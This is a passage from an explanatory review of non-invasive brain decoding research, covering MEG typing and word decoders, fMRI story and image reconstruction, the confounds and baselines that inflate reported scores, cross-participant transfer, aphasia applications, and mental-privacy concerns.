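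- At the sentence stage, the language model Qwen3-4B receives both the letters and the word embeddings and writes out a corrected sentence. The researchers fine-tuned it on the brain data for this job.

The Decoder gives the error rates with and without the later stages:

| Version of the decoder | Character error | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with the first version's type of language model | 26% | 43% |
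| All three stages | 31% | 39% |

The full system, which uses a large language model, gets more words right but also more letters wrong than the version with a simpler language model. When the signal is poor, the large language model still produces a fluent sentence, which can be completely unrelated to the target. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs". The simpler model makes local corrections and stays closer to the letters. Its output is less readable, but readers can see that it contains errors.

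The decoder's word error rate was 22% for the best participant. It got 28% of that person's sentences exactly right and made at most one word error in 47%, which Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) rounds up to "more than half". Meta also contrasts its average word accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% appears to come from an fMRI study with a word error rate of 92–94%, which is a poor benchmark for a typing decoder because fMRI is too slow to separate individual words. Meta says the system can decode in real time, but *The Decoder* reports that it doesn't yet do so.

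The encoder's character error fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data improves accuracy by about the same amount. Going from 20 to 90 hours is a little over two doublings, so each one cut the error by 11 or 12 percentage points. If the trend continued, two more doublings, to 360 hours, would bring the error down to about 2%. The gains must shrink at some point because error can't fall below zero, but nobody knows when that will happen.

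Pooling participants' recordings also helped. In one comparison, the median participant's word error was 66.5% when the system trained only on that person's recordings and 47.8% when it trained on everyone's. Evidently, brains are similar enough that recordings of one person typing can help decode what another person types.

### Finger movements and planning

Typing is a movement, so Brain2Qwerty may simply be detecting which finger moved, and much of the evidence supports this. From MEG data, a simple classifier could distinguish left-hand from right-hand keys 74% of the time, and it was most accurate 40 milliseconds after the key press. When the decoder chose the wrong letter, it tended to choose one close to the correct key (the correlation between keyboard distance and confusion was 0.73). Lévy and colleagues also used an algorithm with no information about hands to sort the convolutional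 network's internal representations of the keys into two groups. The groups exactly matched the left and right halves of the keyboard.

They suggest that typing mistakes also reveal higher-level processes, but this evidence is ambiguous. The correct answer was the letter the person should have typed. Without sentence context, the convolutional network got 52% of letters wrong when the keystroke was correct and 71% when it was a mistake. A decoder that used only finger-movement signals would also do worse on mistakes, because the finger went to a different key. It would still get some right by accident, since neighbouring keys produce similar signals.

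A companion study of the same typists gives better evidence of planning. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate linear model to each moment of the recording. The models predicted the letter, the syllable, the word, and the word in the context of the sentence so far. Context became decodable first, then the word, the syllable and the letter. Words were decodable from about 1.5 seconds before the person began to type them, but a word's first letter only from 0.22 seconds before. Up to five successive letters were decodable at once.

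The brain seems to keep these letters apart by changing the activity pattern for each one over time. A letter remained decodable for about 1.1 seconds, but a model fitted at one moment worked for only 0.28 seconds. Several letters can therefore be represented at once, each at a different stage of its sequence of patterns.

This order is expected if people plan a sentence from the top down, but it is weaker evidence that the recordings contain the meaning of the words. The correlations between predicted and actual embeddings were low, at 0.17 for words and 0.13 for context. Embeddings also contain information other than meaning. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple model could use a word's embedding to predict its length and, in 26% of cases, its first letter, where chance was 12%. A representation of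 the sentence so far also includes words the person has just typed, so some of the early "context" signal could be left over from those words.

Planning signals exist, then, but neither study measured how much they contribute to Brain2Qwerty's output. The second version's signal also comes mainly from the motor cortex. This matters because the intended users can't type, as The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out, though they might still be able to attempt the movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded attempted finger movements from implants in two people after as few as 30 calibration sentences. It is not yet known whether MEG can detect such attempts well enough, because both Brain2Qwerty studies recorded healthy people making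 real movements.

### How overlapping windows reveal word length

Listening to speech involves no finger movements, so a decoder has to identify words from the brain's response to hearing them. d'Ascoli and colleagues, also at Meta, built an influential system that decodes both heard and read words, using recordings from 723 people. The system receives each word's start time and takes a fixed window of signal from that point. A small network processes each window, then a transformer processes all the windows in a sentence together. Adding the transformer raised accuracy by about 50% on average, apparently because it could use context.

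*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found another explanation. The windows are three seconds long, but words in natural speech start a few tenths of a second apart, so neighbouring windows contain mostly the same signal. In the paper's data, neighbouring windows shared 90.6% of their samples on average.

Suppose one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2, and the recording has a sharp bump at 11.0 seconds. The bump is 1.0 seconds into the first window and 0.8 seconds into the second. That difference of 0.2 seconds is the time between the two words, and it is the same whatever caused the bump. In general, a network can find the interval d by sliding one window along the other until they match:

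d = the shift ℓ that minimises Σₙ (xᵢ[n + ℓ] − xᵢ₊₁[n])²

Here xᵢ[n] is the nth sample in the window for word i, and the sum covers the samples where the windows overlap. The interval correlates strongly with how long the word lasted (0.90), and duration narrows down which word it could be, since a word that takes a tenth of a second is much more likely to be "the" than "remarkable".

To test whether the transformer was exploiting this, Jayalath and Parker Jones used about 80 hours of MEG from one person listening to audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. The decoder had to identify the 50 most frequent words, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 2%. For the control, they generated an artificial signal of smooth random pulses, unrelated to the speech, and cut it into windows at the true word onsets, so the windows still overlapped but contained no brain activity. In a second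 control, they generated a new signal for every window, which also removed the overlap.

| Input | Word timing available | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG, sentence decoded together | Yes | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal with overlapping windows | Yes | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | Yes | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each window decoded separately | No | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal without overlap | No | 5.8% |

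The decoder performed almost as well without brain data as with real MEG. The networks trained on the synthetic signals, so they could learn to use any non-neural information available. A decoder trained on brain data and then tested on noise cannot do this.

The 9.5% from separate windows shows that the recordings contain information about the words. Chance is a fairer baseline for this result than the 5.8% from the last control, because in that control the network still processed whole sentences and could probably learn something from a word's position. A decoder working on one window has no information about position.

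The effect held up in 32 other listeners and in two other data sets. In two of the original study's nine data sets, people read words that appeared at a constant rate, so the intervals carried no information, and these were the only two in which decoding the words of a sentence together brought no improvement. Context could still help in principle. Jayalath and Parker Jones retrained the transformer on sentences without overlapping windows, and it did no better than decoding each word separately. But they had assembled those sentences from different recordings, which also removes any brain activity that carries over from word to word.

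Brain2Qwerty's first version also processes overlapping windows together, so keystroke intervals might have given it a similar shortcut, but they explain little of its performance. In the same kind of control, synthetic signals gave a balanced character accuracy of 6.8%, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% for guessing. (Errors on rare letters pull the balanced score down.) The second version has no windows aligned to keystrokes, so it can't use this particular shortcut.

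Several later systems for heard words build on the approach of d'Ascoli and colleagues, and their rising scores need the same check. In *MEG2text*, Yang and Duan (2026) report that the correct word was among their decoder's top ten of 50 candidates 64.12% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This score is about 17 percentage points higher than an earlier system's, and part of the gain came from fixing implementation errors. The decoder still requires each word's start time, and the score alone doesn't show how much of it depends on timing.

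The shortcut also complicates claims about scaling. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with more training data and with averaging over repeated words. Both could help a network learn how long each word typically lasts. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a decoder is getting better at reading brain activity, unless a synthetic control trained on the same amounts of data does not improve.

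### Better sentences without the shortcut

Removing the timing information lowered single-word accuracy from 22.3% to 9.5%, which looks like a step backwards. But it made whole sentences easier to decode. Jayalath and Parker Jones call their decoder SimpleB2T. It drops the transformer, has about a tenth as many parameters as the earlier system, and processes each window separately. It then combines the predictions from up to five recordings of the same word and adds a language model, choosing the sentence with the highest score:

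score = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ + λ log P(sentence)

Each A measures how well the brain recordings support the word in that position, P(sentence) is the language model's prior, and λ sets the prior's weight. The best value of λ on separate development sentences fell from 1.5 with one recording per word to 0.5 with five, so the decoder relied less on the prior as the neural evidence improved.

On 100 short sentences of the kind a patient might say, SimpleB2T had a word error rate of 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five. With five recordings, the error rate was 74.3% using the brain data alone and 73.8% using the language model alone. Combining them lowers the error rate because they make different mistakes. The earlier decoder with the same language model had an error rate of 79.4%, higher than that of the language model alone.

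The 36.6% word error was achieved under favourable conditions. The vocabulary had 92 words, and the decoder was given each word's start time and the number of words in the sentence. The language model's prompt also specified that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, word error was 55.2%.

The listener never heard most of these sentences as a whole, let alone thought them. For "Can you give me some water?", the researchers took responses to "can", "you" and the other words from different places in the recordings and put them in order. This prevents overlap and fairly tests whether the responses identify words, but it doesn't show that a person could ask for water this way. That would require decoding the person's inner speech and detecting when each word starts.

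### Tracing a score to its source

In May 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues proposed in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* that researchers trace every gain in decoding performance to its source. They distinguish three sources, each with its own test: structural shortcuts, such as the length of a recording; evidence in the brain's response to a particular stretch of speech; and context combined across several stretches.

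They began with a decoder that received MEG recordings of whole sentences, which differed in length, and ranked candidates for the next piece of text. It put the right one first 90.6% of the time. With random noise of the same length in place of the MEG, it still scored 66.3%, because length helped to identify the sentence. When all the inputs had the same length, the scores fell to 5.10% for MEG and 1.53% for noise, so most of the original 90.6% had come from length.

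To measure how much the brain recordings contributed, the team switched to a task with a fixed list of answers, in which the decoder matched three seconds of MEG to one of 1,464 audio clips. Nothing the test participants heard appeared in the training data, even in recordings from other people. The decoder chose the right clip 44.4% of the time, while guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. This is solid evidence that MEG can distinguish stretches of heard speech, though the decoder may rely on sound as much as on words.

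When the decoder was wrong, it usually picked a clip from the wrong sentence. To measure what context could add, the researchers gave a bonus to candidate sentences supported by several neighbouring windows, without changing the decoder or its scores. Accuracy rose to 52.1%. As they gradually mixed in MEG from the wrong moments, the gain shrank to zero, which suggests that context was amplifying real neural evidence. However, the method requires information about which windows belong to the same sentence, and a small change can make its accuracy misleading. Without a correction for the number of clips in each sentence, accuracy rose to 71.2%, largely because the bonus then favoured long sentences.

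Fixed-length windows solved the problem here because the decoder processed each window separately. In the system that Jayalath and Parker Jones examined, these windows caused the leak because a transformer could compare them. A control that works for one design can fail for another, so researchers have to ask what each input reveals apart from brain activity and then train a decoder on that information alone. The same applies to classifiers that read information out of artificial neural networks.

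The choice of baseline also affects how large the brain's contribution appears. SimpleB2T with its language model had a word error rate of 97.1% when given noise and 88.3% when given real brain responses in the wrong order. The language model alone did better, at 73.8%, because misleading input pulls it away from plausible sentences. The correct brain data therefore appear to remove about 60 percentage points of error when compared with noise, but 37 when compared with the language model alone, which is the better estimate of what they add. The shuffled test still shows that the decoder depends on the response to the right word and not on some general property of MEG.

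A semantic similarity score can hide a failure that a word error rate would expose. Zhang and colleagues compared the fixed output "the the" with the correct sentences, using a common measure of semantic similarity with a maximum of 1. The fixed output scored 0.868 despite a word error rate of 95%, which was higher than the similarity score of roughly 0.84 reported for an actual MEG decoder.

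## The gist of a story recovered from fMRI

fMRI is too slow to separate individual words, so a decoder that uses it to follow speech has to target something broader, such as meaning. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that targets meaning in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. The team built a separate decoder for each person and tested it on stories that person had not heard during training.

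### Searching for text that fits the scan

The decoder is built around an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from text. The team used GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, to turn each word, together with the few words before it, into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each voxel, linear regression finds the weights that best predict its activity from those numbers, allowing for the blood's slow response. Because similar words have similar embeddings, the model can also predict the response to sentences that nobody heard in training.

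No prediction matches a scan exactly, so the decoder needs a way to tell a wrong text from a noisy recording. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, set out the method, which treats the recording R as the predicted activity for a text S plus random noise:

log P(R | S) = −½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − R̂(S)) + constant

R̂(S) is the prediction, and Σ describes how the noise in each voxel varies with the noise in the others. Take two voxels whose noise has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both are one unit above the prediction, the mismatch (everything after the −½) is 1.1. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, it is 10. The second error counts much more heavily against the text because noise often pushes these two voxels in the same direction.

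There are too many possible texts to test them all, so the decoder uses a beam search, which keeps a short list of partial texts. A language model proposes likely next words for each one, the encoding model predicts the activity that each extended text would evoke, and the decoder keeps the few whose predicted activity best matches the scan. It repeats this to the end of the recording. The decoder considers only words that the language model proposes, so it may never test the right word if the story takes a turn that is very unlikely under that model.

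### Why the output is a paraphrase

When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, explains that the wording differs because the fMRI signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after a burst of neural activity, so a single brain image can reflect more than 20 words.

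Blurring 20 words together loses their order and most of the words, but the topic survives because words spoken close together usually concern the same thing. The features also make the exact wording hard to recover. A sentence about lacking a licence and one about not having learned to drive have similar feature values, so the encoding model predicts similar activity for both, and the scan gives little basis for choosing between them.

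Small words can matter a lot, though. In this example "I" became "she", and UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) includes another example with the same error. That would be a serious mistake if someone were trying to tell a nurse which person is in pain.

UT Austin News reports that the decoder's output closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. The researchers hand-picked the published examples to illustrate typical behaviour. Antonello and colleagues printed long transcripts from an improved version in full, and these are rougher. At one point the storyteller has no shoes and no wallet. One participant's decoder produced "i have no savings but i'm not homeless", which is loosely related because it is about being short of money. Another participant's decoder produced a passage about being exhausted and wanting coffee.

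### Measuring a paraphrase against chance

Word error rate, which was 92–94% for the 2023 decoder, is nearly useless for output like this. The Texas group relies more on BERTScore, which measures semantic similarity using a language model's embeddings. In the version that Antonello and colleagues describe, the researchers score each 20-second window of a story and average the results. To find the chance level, they have the language model write texts without brain data and score those the same way. They report how many standard deviations the decoder's score lies above chance.

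A rerun of the 2023 method with 20 hours of training data per person scored 14.6, 14.6 and 18.7 standard deviations above chance. These scores are for whole stories. For the participant with 18.7, the average for a single window was only 3.7. A story of 10 to 15 minutes contains 30 to 45 windows, and averaging over that many independent windows would shrink chance variation by a factor of five to seven. A high whole-story score is therefore very good evidence that the decoder uses the scan, but much weaker evidence of how well it can decode any given sentence.

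Some decoders gain nothing from the scan. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct design on recordings of the same kind. They fed brain activity and a few of the preceding words into Llama 3.2, a newer and larger language model, which had to predict one word for every two-second scan. It ranked the correct next word first among 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, the score stayed at about 43%, because the model was predicting from the preceding words and its knowledge of English.

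The 2023 design is less prone to this failure. The language model generates all its candidates and the scan is used to rank them, so an uninformative scan would produce text no better than the chance texts. In the same study, an improved version of that older decoder scored 0.149 on a measure of word overlap that also credits synonyms, compared with 0.029 for the Llama system's story-length output. The two tests used different people and stories, so the gap is only approximate.

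### Imagined stories and silent films

The participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. This is easier than transcribing a new thought, because the participants deliberately imagined a set story and the output only had to resemble it more than the other four. Still, no sound was playing, so the decoder can't have relied on the brain's response to hearing speech.

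The results with silent films are more surprising. Participants watched four short clips without language, and the decoder, trained only on spoken stories, produced text that described some of the events. The team compared this text with the audio descriptions written for blind viewers, and Freeman reports that they were significantly more similar than chance would predict. The most natural explanation is that seeing an event and hearing about it evoke partly similar activity, at least at the coarse scale of voxels, though some participants may have narrated the films silently to themselves. If that explanation is right, this kind of decoder can pick up some thoughts that aren't in words, which the phoneme decoders in speech implants cannot do.

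### Several regions carry the story

The team also ran the decoder on three language-related regions separately. By most measures, it performed far above chance with each region alone. According to NIH, using only the prefrontal region, or only an association region where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, the decoder could reproduce most of the word sequences it found using the whole brain.

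This rules out information about a story's meaning being confined to one place, but it doesn't show that the regions all do the same thing with that information. One might help work out what the sentences mean while another builds a picture of the scene or reacts to the plot, and a decoder could recover the topic from any of them. A single region could also produce the information and send it to the others. Because fMRI blurs activity over ten seconds, nobody could see the order in which the information arrived. To find out which regions a listener needs to understand the story, researchers would have to disrupt them.

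Some parts of the cortex contribute more than others. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a newer decoder using recordings from people who heard or read stories in Chinese, English or French. They blanked out the input from one patch of cortex at a time and measured how much worse the decoder did. Both temporal lobes mattered most in all three languages. When they applied a decoder trained in one language to another, it did better with input from areas where meanings were arranged most alike in the two languages. These were mostly association areas, far removed from the regions that handle raw sensation and movement.

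### Tests of cooperation

The 2023 team expected people to worry about misuse and ran two kinds of test. In the first, they applied each decoder to someone other than the person it was built for, and the output was unintelligible. In the second, participants tried to resist their own decoders. While a story played, they silently named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story, and the decoder could not recover the story they were hearing.

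The team concluded that decoding needs a person's cooperation both during hours of training and when the decoder is used. It makes sense that people could resist the decoder, because it depends on activity that goes with understanding a story, and a listener who is busy with something else takes in less of the story. But the tests involved three people and one generation of software. According to Freeman, Tang told reporters at the time that "this could all change as technology gets better".

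### Transferring a decoder to someone else

Tang and Huth found a way to transfer a decoder from one person to another, and published it in *Current Biology* in February 2025. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, their 2024 conference version, describes the steps. The researchers build decoders for reference participants, who each listen to ten hours of stories. They then scan the new person and the reference participants during the same small set of stories or films. Using these shared recordings, they fit a linear regression that predicts activity in each voxel of a reference brain from many voxels in the new person's brain. They can then convert any new scan of that person into the activity a reference brain would probably have shown, and run the existing decoder on it.

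The first test failed because two people don't represent the same idea in exactly the same voxels. Transfer works because the converter learns from the recordings how their brain activity corresponds, without relying on anatomy.

The researchers decoded each of three participants using the other two as references:

| Data from the person being decoded | Score, in standard deviations above chance |
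|---|---|
| 10 hours of stories, with their own decoder | 15.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories, with other people's decoders | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films, with other people's decoders | 8.3 |

With about a ninth of the data, the transferred decoders reached 54–60% of the score and beat decoders trained from scratch on the same amount of data from the new person. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from a decoder aligned using only films. The storyteller said "I'm a waitress at an ice cream parlor" and explained that it was not what she wanted to do. The decoder's output began "I was at a job I thought was boring".

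Transfer still requires long recordings, but they can come from the reference participants instead of the person being decoded. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used eight people with 13.5 hours of data each, reports that recording one person for longer helps a decoder more than adding people.

Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, applied the same idea to maps of what each voxel responds to, but converted in the other direction, from the reference brains to the new one. Suppose a voxel's response in the new brain is approximately 0.6 times that of reference voxel A plus 0.3 times that of reference voxel B. If words about food raise A by two units and B by one, the model predicts that they will raise the new voxel by 1.5. In four participants, maps made this way were more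 accurate than maps made from the same amount of the new person's data alone. The maps improved with more hours of data from each reference participant and with more reference participants, so decoders that use the same method may well improve as more reference recordings become available.

### People with aphasia

The main medical reason for this work is aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people with aphasia report that they know what they want to say but can't find the words. The speech implants described earlier may not help them, because those implants read attempts to pronounce words, and people with aphasia have trouble finding the words to pronounce. Many also struggle to understand speech, which makes hours of training on stories a poor option, but silent films avoid that problem.

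Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, tested fMRI decoders on two stroke survivors. One had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking, and the other had severe difficulty with both speaking and understanding. Each watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the researchers transferred decoders to them from three healthy people. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and new stories. In the parts of the cortex that the stroke had spared, concepts were arranged consistently with those of the healthy participants. It probably helps that several regions carry the information, since a stroke rarely destroys all of them. In April 2026, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke* also reported continuous text decoded from people with different kinds of aphasia.

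A separate group, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026), tested single concepts in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*. They showed 57 pictures of objects such as a carrot or a harp to six people with long-standing aphasia and eight healthy adults, who silently thought of features of each object. The researchers could identify the object from brain activity well above chance in both groups, and accuracy had no measurable relationship with how impaired a person's language was. With only six people with aphasia, all mildly or moderately affected, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. The pictures were on the screen for the first four seconds of each trial, so part of the signal may come from seeing the object.

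All of these studies decoded something the researchers had chosen and could check. A useful device would have to decode a message that only the patient knows, which is much harder to test. Huth told Live Science that the next step was to build an interface that people with aphasia could use to produce the language they want.

### Privacy after transfer

The 2023 argument that privacy was protected rested on the claims that a decoder needs many hours of recordings from the person it is used on, that nobody can collect these without the person's cooperation, and that the person can still spoil the result afterwards. Transfer largely removes the first safeguard, since about 70 minutes of recordings is now enough for a rough gist.

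The second safeguard is weaker too. A person must still lie motionless in a scanner and watch the films. But as Tang and Huth point out, people can no longer tell from the kind of data they provide what others could decode with it. A volunteer who agrees to watch cartoons has little reason to think the recording could help decode language. In principle, people who took part in film experiments years ago may already have supplied enough data, because a researcher could show the same films to new reference participants.

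Guo and colleagues used no alignment recordings. They ran people's scans through decoders trained entirely on other people who had heard the story in a different language. In all six combinations of Chinese, English and French, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the story than text produced by the same search with random scores in place of the brain data. A decoder trained on Chinese listeners also helped to identify which of 12 passages a separate group of French speakers was hearing. A decoder trained only on other people can therefore now recover some of a story's meaning. However, text can be closer to the story than random output and still be impossible to follow. The decoder also needs the start time of each piece of a word, which nobody has for a private thought.

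The newer studies haven't overturned the third safeguard, resistance. They tested people who were paying attention, so they don't show whether naming animals would still block a decoder, and decoders have improved since the original test. Antonello and colleagues raised the average score from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations by using a larger language model and combining the results of 50 slightly different decoders, though this took about 500 hours of computing on a high-end chip for a 15-minute scan.

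Decoders can probably still improve, because the recordings contain a good deal of information that current ones miss. In the same study, the researchers ranked the true passage among more than 140,000 others by how well each fitted the scan. They then replaced the encoding model's predictions with the average of nine other scans of the same person hearing the same story, as a stand-in for a near-perfect model. The ranking improved by 2.7 bits, which typically cut the number of wrong passages ranked above the right one by a factor of about six.

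For now, the scanner itself is a barrier, since nobody can be scanned by fMRI without noticing. The 2023 team considered a portable alternative, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. When they blurred their fMRI data to imitate its lower resolution, the decoder got worse but still worked to some extent. People can also resist only during the scan, a limit that better hardware wouldn't change. Antonello and colleagues got their improvement by running new software on existing recordings.

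## Seen and remembered scenes reconstructed from fMRI

fMRI suits pictures better than speech. A photograph can stay on the screen for several seconds, so the slow blood signal matters less. The early visual areas also form a map of the visual field, so a scan can reveal roughly where things are in a picture as well as what they are. Since about 2023, decoders have turned such scans into photographic images that can look strikingly like what the person saw. Researchers disagree about how much of each image comes from the scan.

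### From voxels to a picture

Most of these decoders learn from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. An image model such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions, converts each training photograph into an embedding. Regression then finds the weights that best predict each number in the embedding from the voxels. Given a new scan, the decoder estimates the embedding of the image the person is viewing and passes it to a generator, usually a diffusion model. Guided by the embedding, the diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step.

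The system in *MindEye2* (2024) scored best on nearly all measures when it appeared. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to convert each person's voxels into a format shared across people. A neural network then estimates the CLIP embedding, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns it into a picture. Because the later stages are the same for everyone, an hour of scans is enough to adapt the system to a new person. No system clearly leads for seen pictures today. In a 2026 comparison discussed below, the top three systems, including MindEye2, were within 1.3 percentage points of one another.

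Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, adapted MindEye2 to work while the person is still in the scanner. They used a common 3-tesla machine and about an hour of training data from one participant, who was also an author. The fastest version finishes its picture about 14.5 seconds after the photograph appears, including 7.9 seconds waiting for the blood to respond and 4.6 seconds generating the image. To measure how speed affected accuracy, the team replayed the recorded scans through several versions and tested how often each picked the right photograph out of 50, where guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

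| Analysis | Time to a picture | Right photograph picked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast real-time | 14.5 seconds | 36% |
| Slow real-time | 36 seconds | 58% |
| At the end of a run | 2.7 minutes | 66% |
| Offline, one viewing | About a day | 76% |
| Offline, average of three viewings | About a day | 90% |

Waiting probably helps because a new photograph appeared every four seconds, so the brain's responses overlapped, and later data make it easier to separate them. The table covers identification but not the drawings. An automated test compared each of the fast version's drawings with the right photograph and a wrong one. The right one was the better match only 62.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

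### Familiar test pictures and shuffled scans

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, argued that much of the apparent success came from the choice of test pictures and from the generator's prior. They compared two systems from 2023, one by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto and another called Brain-Diffuser, with an older method called iCNN. iCNN adjusts an image until its features in an image-recognition network match those decoded from the scan.

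They found that the NSD photographs fall into only about 40 groups, and that a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe each group. The training and test pictures come largely from the same groups, and a test picture's closest matches in the training set often have the same layout. A decoder could therefore do well by recognising "giraffe" and having the generator produce a typical giraffe photograph. Newer systems still use this data set. For example, *NeuroFlow* (2026) trains on 9,000 NSD photographs per person and tests on 1,000 others.

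Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the decoder could handle kinds of pictures missing from its training data. They removed one group at a time, such as all the skiing pictures, and checked whether the embedding decoded from brain activity for a skiing picture was closer to the average for skiing than to the averages for the other groups. Accuracy was substantially lower for every group, often falling to 0%, than in a control that used the same number of training pictures from all groups.

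The mathematics of regression helps to explain this. The embedding that a linear decoder predicts is always a weighted sum of the embeddings in its training data:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the embeddings of the N training pictures, and the scan determines only the weights m. Suppose the training set contains surfers, with the embedding (1, 0, 0), and giraffes, with (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has the form (a, b, 0). If a plain circle has the embedding (0, 0, 1), the decoder cannot predict it from any scan. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Seeing Without Seeing* that the formula rules out new embeddings only when there are fewer training pictures than numbers in the embedding. With more pictures, ridge regression can still pull predictions towards the familiar groups. In simulations, training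 on more kinds of example solved the problem, but training on many examples of the same few kinds did not.

The critics also trained and tested the systems on Deeprecon, a data set whose test photographs belong to categories missing from the training set. The two newer systems produced realistic but much less accurate pictures, and when the test image was a simple geometric shape, their pictures looked quite unlike it. iCNN gave recognisable results on both data sets. The comparison between methods needs some caution, because two of the critics had helped to develop iCNN and the analysis used one participant from each data set, but neither fact explains why the newer systems produced realistic scenes for plain shapes.

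In one test, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, so that the scans no longer contained any information about which picture had been seen. They then had Takagi and Nishimoto's system generate five images for each target picture and kept the one most similar to the target. Some of these still looked like convincing reconstructions. Takagi and Nishimoto had selected their published images in the same way, but the Brain-Diffuser team had not.

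When given a photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain activity, the newer systems generated the right kind of scene but did not reproduce the photograph's appearance. Even a perfect brain decoder could have done no better with the same generators. iCNN did reproduce the appearance of photographs from their true features.

A common way of scoring these systems can hide all of this. In pairwise identification, the output has to be closer to the right picture than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If the test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category but nothing else, its expected accuracy is:

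accuracy = (1/k) × 50% + (1 − 1/k) × q

where q is its accuracy when the two pictures belong to different categories. If q is 100%, a test set with 40 categories gives a score of 98.75%, even though the decoder can't tell one giraffe photograph from another.

### Imagined pictures

Reconstructing pictures that people only imagine is a harder task, and it provides one reply to the critics. The NSD-Imagery benchmark uses scans of the eight people from the original data set. They memorised letters that stood for six simple shapes (bars and crosses), six complex pictures and six words such as "banana". In the scanner they saw a letter and an empty frame for three seconds and imagined the matching item in the frame. *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, 2025) reported that simple linear decoders worked better on these scans than complex decoders, which tend to overfit to seen pictures.

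Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built a system on that finding and compared it with others. All the systems, including the new one, were trained only on seen pictures. Human judges compared the target with two reconstructions from the same system, one made from the right scans and one from scans for a different item of the same type. The generator had shaped both, so judges couldn't pick the right one by its polish alone. The table shows how often they chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

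| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Complex pictures, seen | Complex pictures, imagined | Words, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |

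The complex pictures are a weak test of detail because they show different things, such as a surfer or some doughnuts, so a judge can choose correctly from the category alone. The shapes are a better test because all six consist of black bars on grey, and nothing like them appears in the training photographs. MIRAGE's score of 80.8% on the shapes therefore suggests that it recovers some layout even from an unfamiliar kind of image. But Kneeland and colleagues also report that the systems fill in the shapes with seemingly random objects. This fits both sides of the argument, with the layout coming from the scan and the objects from the generator. When the team varied how strongly the generator influenced the result, people could still identify the pictures even when its influence was very low.

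MindEye2 was the best at reconstructing seen complex pictures but performed at chance on imagined shapes. Brain activity is noisier during imagery than during viewing and contains less spatial detail, and a complex network can fit the noise as if it were signal. MIRAGE uses ridge regression with no neural network after it. The image embedding that guides its generator has 768 numbers, compared with about 426,000 for MindEye2. MIRAGE combines this embedding with a text-description embedding and a blurry sketch of the layout. It then generates 16 candidates and keeps the one closest to another set of features decoded from the scan. This selection doesn't use the target picture, unlike the one Shirakawa and colleagues criticised.

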